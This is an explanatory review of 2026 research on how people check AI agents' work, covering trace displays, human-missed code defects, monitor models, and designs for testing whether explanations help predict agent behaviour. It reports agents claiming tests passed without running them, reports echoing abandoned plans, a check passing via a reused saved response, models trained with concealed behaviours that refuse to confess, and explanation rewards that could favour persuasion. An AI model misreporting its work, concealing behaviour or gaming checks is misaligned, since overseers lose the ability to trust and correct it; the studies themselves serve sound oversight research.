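Better displays can make an agent's work quicker to check, but the studies below don't show that they help people catch more errors. In two small experiments with web agents, people who saw a redesigned display finished sooner and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve. In a third experiment, programmers missed most of the hidden defects in a coding agent's code and were usually confident that the code was correct.

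In all three experiments, people looked for errors in an agent's finished work, and the researchers knew which results were wrong. This resembles the studies that planted errors in short reasoning traces, but a long run has far more places where an error could be.

### What the user comes back to

Someone who asks an agent to compare ticket prices may come back ten minutes later to a single figure. That figure depends on which pages the agent opened or skipped, and on assumptions it may never have mentioned, such as where the user's family lives.

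Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did in 5,851 real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, which isn't necessarily a fault because any useful summary leaves out most of the steps. A bigger problem is that some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36, but they had picked the claims to cover every verdict of an automatic checker, so this isn't an estimate for reports in general.

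They also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what the agent did. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured it. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report can't score as closer to the plan than to the log.

An agent's statement that it has checked its work is also weak evidence. *Soei* (2026) examined to-do items that coding agents marked as completed after editing, and found no check between the two steps for 57.8% of them. The true share may be lower, because an audit confirmed only 22 of 30 interactions that the software had classed as unchecked. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents almost always checked their solutions on a benchmark, but many wrong solutions passed the checks.

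People can instead read the whole log, which often contains evidence of the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and in 72% of the runs something in the log contradicted it before the end. A language model made these judgements, and no person has checked a sample of them. Even if they are right, the evidence is hard to find. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled 96 web-browsing runs by hand and judged that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

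### What people missed in the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Its trace shows the plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

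In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. The researchers then checked the final results:

- Adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart went wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts.
- Saving all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site to a file went wrong in 5 of 10.
- Working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in 10 of 12.

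In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants; three noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

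Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and several didn't follow up on their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes but left the error uncorrected, thinking five was probably good enough.

### Three shorter summaries

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand from finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with phrases linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification was a checklist of the task's requirements, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for instance that the family wouldn't bring guests to the museum.

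With each design, participants judged two wrong results and one right one. They could also answer that there wasn't enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Correct when the result was wrong | Correct when the result was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
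| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification but also took longest. Each design had its own set of tasks, so easier questions may explain part of the difference. The percentages for wrong results are also based on few judgements, with 9, 12 and 15 correct out of 23.

On average, participants liked the specification best and the flowchart least of the three, which matched how well they did with each. The original trace was their least favourite overall, but those who also ranked the designs by how well they supported checking put it first because of its detail.

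### Why a reasonable process is convincing

Six of the 12 participants defended a wrong result by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable or logical. They compared the agent's steps with what they would have done themselves, which is a good way to judge a plan but can't reveal a mistake in carrying it out. For the aquarium question, a sensible plan is to look up the daily prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. The plan looks the same whether the agent read the youth price on the website or made it up. A flowchart mostly shows the plan, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it.

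Supporting evidence could have the same effect. Some participants accepted a wrong result because they could see a screenshot for every requirement they had thought of, and several didn't open all the screenshots.

People also used the process to find real errors, so leaving it out isn't a good solution either. One participant rejected a result because the agent had skipped a required check on whether a reviewer had a child. With the specification, some people lost track of how the pieces fitted together, and they returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary.

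### A faster interface that caught no more errors

The final interface showed the specification next to the full trace, and clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the results in each set were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 results correctly (77%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, so overreliance didn't change, and they accepted 46% of wrong results both times. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from participants accepting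 more of the right results.

Their confidence did change. Participants rated it from 1 to 7 after each judgement, and the number of judgements is in brackets:

| Judgement | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right result | 5.05 (22) | 4.71 (24) |
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.64 (11) | 4.82 (11) |
| Rejected a wrong result | 3.54 (13) | 4.23 (13) |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong result were much less sure than people who accepted a right one, so doubt was a good reason to check again. This difference disappeared with the new interface.

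The green ticks may be part of the reason, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, that requirement got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two interfaces.

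### How much 12 people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, pooled across the two conditions. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

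Take the time people needed when they caught an error, which averaged 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −41/62 ≈ −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster. The main results were:

| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
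| Time, when people caught the error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, when people missed the error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide. The one for time includes zero, so the interface may not have made people faster. The one for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't rule out that the interface helps people find errors. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. Some participants probably missed more than one error, but the formula treats every judgement as if it came from a different person, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

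Twelve people are enough to discover how people make mistakes. If half of them explain their mistakes by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable, designers should take the problem seriously even without a precise estimate of how common it is.

Zhang and colleagues also found this pattern of speed and confidence, which makes it more believable. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and shows them live, with the evidence highlighted in red and the agent's filters still applied. Fourteen people each handled eight tasks, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat interface that gave the answer and source links. They had to submit the correct answer, whether or not the agent had found it. With HANSEL, they averaged 130 seconds on the tasks they got right, compared with 168 without it, and their confidence was 6.05 out of 7, compared with 4.82. Both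 differences were significant. Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.29). When the agent's answer was wrong, people corrected it 67.9% of the time with HANSEL and 60.7% without it.

The explanations in the delivery-robot experiment raised both accuracy and confidence, but they let people check the robot's choice directly. People can't tell from the page a web agent relied on whether the agent should have looked at a different one.

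### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, kept the interface the same and varied the quality of the agent's code. Thirty-six people who knew Python used a coding agent to write six short functions for a gym's software. The agent's code was correct for two functions. For another two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. For the remaining two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

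Participants readily noticed the visible failures and couldn't move on until the checks passed. The paper gives detection rates and confidence ratings only for the silent defects. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for fixed ones (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round of tasks, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

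Difficulty hardly affected confidence either. One function was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged back-to-back classes. Only 1 of 12 people caught this defect, yet the group's confidence averaged 4.08. In the easiest task, 9 of 12 people found the defect and confidence averaged 4.50.

In that easier task, the function had to total each gym member's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers went through the logs to see how far people got towards a test like that:

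| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so laziness isn't a good explanation for the misses. The largest share of misses came from checks that didn't target a specific problem, such as asking the agent to "check" the code or rerunning an example. In five cases, people had the evidence but misread it.

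Participants who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, and some of the pauses may have been spent waiting for the agent. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

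After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Seeing a failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is only weak evidence.

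Everyone had the same interface, so the study can't show that the agent's messages caused the misses or the high confidence. People might have done just as badly with only the code and the passing checks. The study does show that people can be confident and wrong about an agent's work without any special explanation. It also shows why the choice of errors matters, since participants would have looked like good reviewers if Dissanayake and colleagues had tested only visible failures.

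### Pointing people to the choices that matter

If people miss errors mostly because they don't know what to check, software could help by identifying it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that a second language model, the monitor, read the run and flag the agent's most consequential choices, with the evidence for each. For example, an agent might quietly drop incomplete records from a dataset, which changes what the results apply to.

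A long log is also hard for a monitor to read, so ordinary software first organizes it into an "evidence-grounded behavior graph". The software puts each request next to the actions the agent took in response and what the agent reported back, groups these by task, and links them to the original log. A similar graph for code connects each result to the conditions and operations that produce it.

The researchers tested eight models as monitors, with and without the graph. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only the session up to that point and had to identify the decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence. With the graph, the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose by 3 to 12 percentage points across all eight models, and the best models reached 61%.

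Another test used code with five planted changes that passed the existing tests, much like the silent defects in the gym software. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the lines the monitor flagged matched the changed lines. Every model again improved with the graph, with scores ranging from 0.26 to 0.56 without it and from 0.41 to 0.71 with it. In both tests, the monitor's instructions stated that there was something to find, and in the second they gave the exact number of changes. A person reviewing an agent's work does not have this information.

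Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks with known pitfalls. In one, a check of an online service passed only because the agent reused an old saved response. In another, a new method beat the baseline after getting a different search budget. Codex told the user about all five problems with the added review and none without it. The cases were chosen as demonstrations and the study had no human participants, so it's unknown whether people would catch more errors with this help.

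A monitor that looks for questionable choices may help people catch more errors than HANSEL does. HANSEL leaves out abandoned plans and keeps the pages that led to the agent's answer, but in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log often contained evidence that contradicted the agent's conclusion and that no agent had used. The monitor is more likely to bring up such evidence. People would still have to interpret the evidence correctly, which the gym programmers failed to do in 5 of the 35 cases where their own checks had exposed the defect.

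## How must the tests change for language-model agents?

Researchers can keep most of the tests from XRL, but they need different questions, answer keys based on repeated runs, and stricter control groups. A Ms. Pac-Man agent chooses from nine actions, pursues a reward that its designers wrote down, and doesn't explain itself. A coding agent can write almost any command. Nobody knows exactly what goal it learned, and its training shaped its explanations as well as its actions.

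### Ask about claims, not exact actions

In the game studies, people picked the agent's next action from a short list or clicked on its target. A coding agent's next action might be a long command, and two commands that look different can do the same thing. Gyevnar and Towers suggest showing people only some of the actions when there are too many to list, but the difficulty of the question then depends on which wrong options the researchers choose.

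Researchers can instead ask whether a specific claim about the agent's behaviour is true. In the example of the program that prints the wrong date, the claim might be that the agent will edit the test file. Anyone can check this in the agent's log, whatever commands the agent used.

Karvonen and colleagues used claims of this kind in their prediction test, each about the effect of one edit to a request. They removed claims where the edit changed several things at once, and claims about behaviour that varied for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording. They also tried having a language model grade written explanations directly, but the grades were unreliable because an explanation was often close to the real cause without quite matching it.

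Counterfactual prediction can also work for longer texts. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it from yes-or-no answers to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped people predict the summaries, but the results for medical suggestions left much more room for improvement. Limpijankit and colleagues think the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. That is mildly encouraging for coding, although neither task involved an agent.

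Some explanations are too vague to support any prediction, and software can find some of these before a study begins. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn written explanations of a policy into explicit rules, such as "take this action when one quantity is low and another is high". Their software compares the rules with the agent's recorded behaviour. It counts the situations that no rule covers and the conditions that appear under more than one action.

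### Keep the answer out of the explanation

A reasoning trace often ends with the action the agent is about to take, which gives away the answer to a next-action question.

Deleting the stated decision from an explanation may not stop a reader from inferring it. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write explanations of decisions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o try to infer each decision from its explanation. When the researchers masked every explicit mention of the decision, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The remaining text, such as a detailed calculation, usually still revealed the decision.

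It's better to explain one decision and ask about another, as the tank and StarCraft studies did. For a coding agent, the second decision could come from an altered version of the task or from a later task in the same codebase.

Even then, an explanation can help people for the wrong reason. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictors would have to rely on the explanations. The researchers then added a fake explanation method that only revealed which label meant which class. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat all the real methods in the comparison.

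Poché and colleagues recommend including a fake explanation like this in any test with hidden labels. In a study of a coding agent, the equivalent could be notes about the codebase written by someone who hasn't seen the agent's work. If people predict the agent as well with these notes as with its trace, the trace probably helped them understand the task rather than the agent.

### Include behaviour that people don't expect

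People know roughly what a competent programmer would do, so they can often predict what a competent agent will do without any explanation. Language models can do this too. Poché and colleagues chose their test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50% of the time. Some predictors that saw only a description of the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes. Real explanations raised the match rate only a little.

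Poché and colleagues therefore suggest including extra cases where the model is wrong. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) similarly chose questions on which the model and its predictor disagreed about the right answer.

Explanations can be most harmful when an agent behaves unexpectedly. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* studied a simulated search-and-rescue team. In some situations, an agent's move fitted two strategies: clearing rubble as soon as possible, or exploring every room first. Given a record of what the agent had seen and done, GPT-4 attributed the move to the rubble-clearing strategy, which seems more sensible, so it was wrong in all 20 cases where the agent was actually exploring. When the researchers replaced the record with decision rules extracted from the agent's behaviour, GPT-4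 identified the strategy correctly in 90% of cases.

Participants predicted the agent much better with the explanations based on these rules than with no explanation. The published estimates imply that the explanations without the rules made predictions worse than having no explanation. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. Some knew that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of a different agent.

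People may also be too optimistic about language models. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants who predicted a chatbot's traits from its instructions tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. A test with only well-behaved agents would miss this error.

However, choosing surprising cases can bias the results. If researchers keep only the questions that one group got wrong, a second group will usually do better on them, because some of the first group's mistakes were bad luck. If only the second group sees explanations, this improvement will look like a benefit of the explanations. Researchers can avoid this by using a pilot group to choose the questions, then recruiting new people for both the control and explanation groups. As with game agents, they should also report surprising and ordinary cases separately.

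### Score forecasts against repeated runs

An agent may act differently each time it receives the same request. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of a coding model's first attempts at the same 980 tasks. The model's temperature was 0, which is meant to make it always choose the most likely next token, but 113 tasks (11.5%) still switched between passing and failing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how small differences in a model's text can grow as an agent works. In a second run, the agent might inspect a different file, write different tests and end with a different fix.

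Suppose a coding agent edits the test file in 70% of its runs on a task. Even someone who understands the agent perfectly can correctly predict whether it will edit the file at most 70% of the time. Counting correct predictions also gives the same score to a person who is 70% sure the agent will edit the file and a person who is certain.

Researchers can instead ask for a probability and calculate the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast q and the outcome y:

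Brier score = (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the agent edits the file and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same formula to reward agents that learn to forecast real events. With a true rate of 70%, a forecast of 0.7 scores on average

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

and a forecast of 1.0 scores

0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

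| Forecast that the agent will edit the test | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

A person who says 90% does no better here than a person who says 50%. For any true rate p, the average score splits into two parts:

average Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) term comes from the agent's randomness, so no explanation can reduce it. The (q − p)² term is the person's error, which researchers can estimate by running the agent many times.

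Ten runs aren't enough to measure p well. If an agent edits the file in 7 of 10 runs, its true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 89%. With 21 of 30, the range narrows to about 52% to 83%. Researchers should also show people traces from several runs, because one trace may be unusual. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times and found wide variation in how much reasoning the agent wrote and how many files it read.

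Agent comparisons need repeated runs too, or the answer key may list the wrong agent as better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 agent runs in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

A Brier score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents designed small experiments and forecast whether a particular result would occur. Their average score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such results occurred elsewhere. But a language model that read only the original paper and the experimental plans did about as well as the agents, so knowing more about how they had designed the experiments gave the agents no measurable advantage.

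Stated probabilities also let researchers measure overconfidence. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were higher than the rate at which the results occurred, while Claude Fable 5.1's were lower.

### Use models with a known tendency

The Ms. Pac-Man researchers could score whether participants identified an agent's goal because they had chosen each agent's reward. A language model learns from text and then from many kinds of feedback, so nobody can write down its single true goal. Researchers can partly solve this by training a model to have a known tendency.

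*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. In a user study, people could read a model's explanations and choose its hidden behaviour from a list. The study should also include an ordinary model and let people answer that nothing is wrong.

Researchers need to check that a model has the tendency they ask people to identify. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model, after allowing for chance. Only seven passed. A study that used the other six might mark people wrong for correctly seeing nothing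 unusual.

The AuditBench models also learned not to confess when asked about their behaviour. A study with these models would test whether people can spot something the model conceals, which is harder than understanding an honest explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to investigate than models that learned it from demonstrations. A study should therefore include models trained in several ways, so that its result doesn't depend on one training method.

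A more serious concern is that implanted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. All three had helped investigators find implanted behaviours, but none improved predictions of behaviour that had arisen naturally. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave unusual concepts that stand out in a model's internal activity. Natural behaviour often depends on an ordinary detail of the request, such as the names of a function's inputs.

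These were software tools, so the result may not apply to people reading explanations. But researchers can easily include both kinds of case. They can score answers to goal questions against the implanted tendencies, and check claims about natural behaviour against repeated runs.

### Retest explanations after training

A fixed procedure produces a Ms. Pac-Man agent's saliency map, but a language model's explanations can change whenever its developers train it. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Developers can also train a model directly to do well on prediction tests.

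Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning traces that helped another model predict answers to altered questions. In one setting, they planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. The predictor had to predict what the model would have answered without the cue. On four datasets, training raised the predictor's score by 31 to 48 points on a measure that also penalizes false alarms. In one trace, the trained model still deferred to the user, but it wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view, so a reader could now tell.

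The improvement didn't extend far beyond the kind of cue used in training. In another experiment, the predictor's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. For more general altered questions, accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better traces. Hase and Potts could tell because they also measured the predictor's accuracy without the traces. Any retest needs this control.

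Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model to describe when it would refuse a request. Another model used these descriptions to write requests that the first model should refuse. The first model refused 36% of them before the training and 92% afterwards. With a simpler version of the reward, models tended to settle on "be safe" as the description of their rule in every situation. That description may be accurate given what the model treats as safe, but it hardly helps a reader predict a refusal.

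Pres and colleagues also used their method in reverse, training the model's behaviour to match its descriptions. If developers do this, researchers need to run the model again to produce a new answer key. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by penalizing changes to the model's ordinary behaviour while it learned to predict the effects of edits. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions didn't improve.

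Training can also make explanations sound more honest without making them more informative. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to judge people's conduct in posts where the user had added an opinion. Before training, the model almost never gave the user's opinion as a reason for its verdict. Afterwards, it did so in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of cases where it hadn't. Researchers who counted only the correct admissions would wrongly conclude that training had made the explanations much more informative.

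### When the reward is a reader's judgement

Yang and colleagues train a language model to write explanations, using a reward that stands in for human judgement. The model receives a situation but not the decision, and writes reasoning that might lead to a decision. Three other language models use the explanation to estimate how likely each possible decision is. These estimates are noisy substitutes for human opinions, so the researchers train a further model to produce cleaner ones. The explanation-writing model gets a higher reward when its explanation makes the actual decision seem more likely.

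The table shows how often GPT-4o inferred the decision from the trained model's explanations, with and without the step that cleans up the rewards.

| Task | Direct rewards from language models | Cleaned-up rewards |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft decisions | 64.0% | 76.4% |
| Professional exam questions | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Maths problems | 69.4% | 80.4% |

Yang and colleagues also tested 45 people, who each saw three randomly chosen samples. On maths problems, people inferred the decision 89.2% of the time with the new explanations, compared with 59.1% and 63.5% with explanations from two other training methods. About 60% of participants found the new explanations the most logical and easiest to follow.

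These differences are large, but they are only between trained explanations, so they don't show how much people gained over having no explanation. The published exam examples also use the correct answer as the decision, so a clear worked solution would let people choose it without learning anything about how an agent behaves. To test whether people had learned about the agent, researchers would need to ask about a different problem, ideally one that the agent gets wrong.

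This kind of reward could also teach persuasion, because it depends on whether readers reach the target decision, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the decision is good. A merely persuasive explanation can receive the same reward as a clear one when the decision is right. If the agent's decision is wrong, the reward favours text that makes the mistake seem natural. Readers would predict the agent better but might also become more likely to accept its mistakes. The reported accuracy figures wouldn't show this effect, because they don't measure whether people accept wrong outputs.

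Developers who train explanations this way should therefore retest prediction and overreliance. They should test with different readers from those that supplied the reward, because the model writing the explanations may learn what those readers find convincing. Yang and colleagues did this part well by testing with GPT-4o and with people.

### A design for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent's explanations help programmers predict what it will do. It could randomly assign programmers to four groups:

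| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| Control | A task and the agent's changes to the code |
| Trace | The same, plus the reasoning trace |
| Summary | The same, plus the agent's final summary |
| Codebase notes | The same, plus notes by someone who hasn't seen the agent's work |

Each person stays in one group, so practice can't explain a difference between the groups.

The company then prepares 40 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the first task is to fix the program that prints the wrong date, and the agent does this by swapping the day and month in the code. In the second task, the code is correct but the test expects the wrong date. People see the agent's work on the first task and give the probability that it will edit the test file in the second. The company has already run the agent on the second task 30 times, and the agent edited the test file in 21 of those runs.

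In half of the pairs, the agent should do something that a pilot group failed to predict. A few more pairs could use a version of the agent trained to change tests instead of fixing code, once researchers have confirmed that it does so.

The main result compares each group's average error with the control group's. The three people below are invented, and the calculations assume the agent's true rate is 70%. Overconfidence is again stated probability minus accuracy, here calculated for the answer each person favours.

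| Person | Forecast | Error, (q − 0.7)² | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 0.25 | 80% − 30% = 50 points |
| Trace, helpful | 60% | 0.01 | 60% − 70% = −10 points |
| Trace, misleading | 5% | 0.42 | 95% − 30% = 65 points |

The misled person might have read a trace in which the agent promised never to touch the tests. Both that person and the control participant would have answered "no" to a yes-or-no question, so counting right answers would not have revealed the harm.

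In a separate task, the programmers accept or reject finished changes, half of which have a defect that the automatic checks miss, as in the study with the gym software. Their decisions give rates of overreliance and underreliance. The company can also record time and satisfaction but should report them separately.

### How many answers the study needs

Many of the studies so far were too small to detect modest improvements. For a simple comparison of right and wrong answers, the number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately

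n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the accuracy without explanations and p₂ the accuracy with them. The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and 5% significance. That means the study has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists.

| Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Answers needed per group |
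|---|---|---|
| 61% | 71% | about 350 |
| 61% | 66% | about 1,450 |
| 61.4% | 63.4% | about 9,200 |

The last row uses the accuracies from Hong and Roth's study, which had 700 predictions in each round. The same people took part in both rounds, so the formula for separate groups doesn't apply exactly. Testing the same people twice can require fewer answers, but practice can affect the result. A company might reasonably decide that a two-point improvement isn't worth collecting 18,400 answers to confirm.

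The answers in the table must be independent, and repeated answers from one person aren't. Some people are good at predicting agents, and others misread every trace in the same way. After ten answers from the same person, an eleventh adds less new information than an answer from someone else. If each person gives m answers, the total needed increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With 20 answers each and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The company would then need about 140 people per group to detect an improvement from 61% to 66%, compared with 73 if all the answers were independent.

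The same problem affects tasks. If everyone judges the same 40 pairs, one misleading trace can lower the whole group's score. Recruiting another thousand programmers would make the result for those 40 pairs more precise, but researchers would need more pairs to find out whether it holds for the agent's other work.
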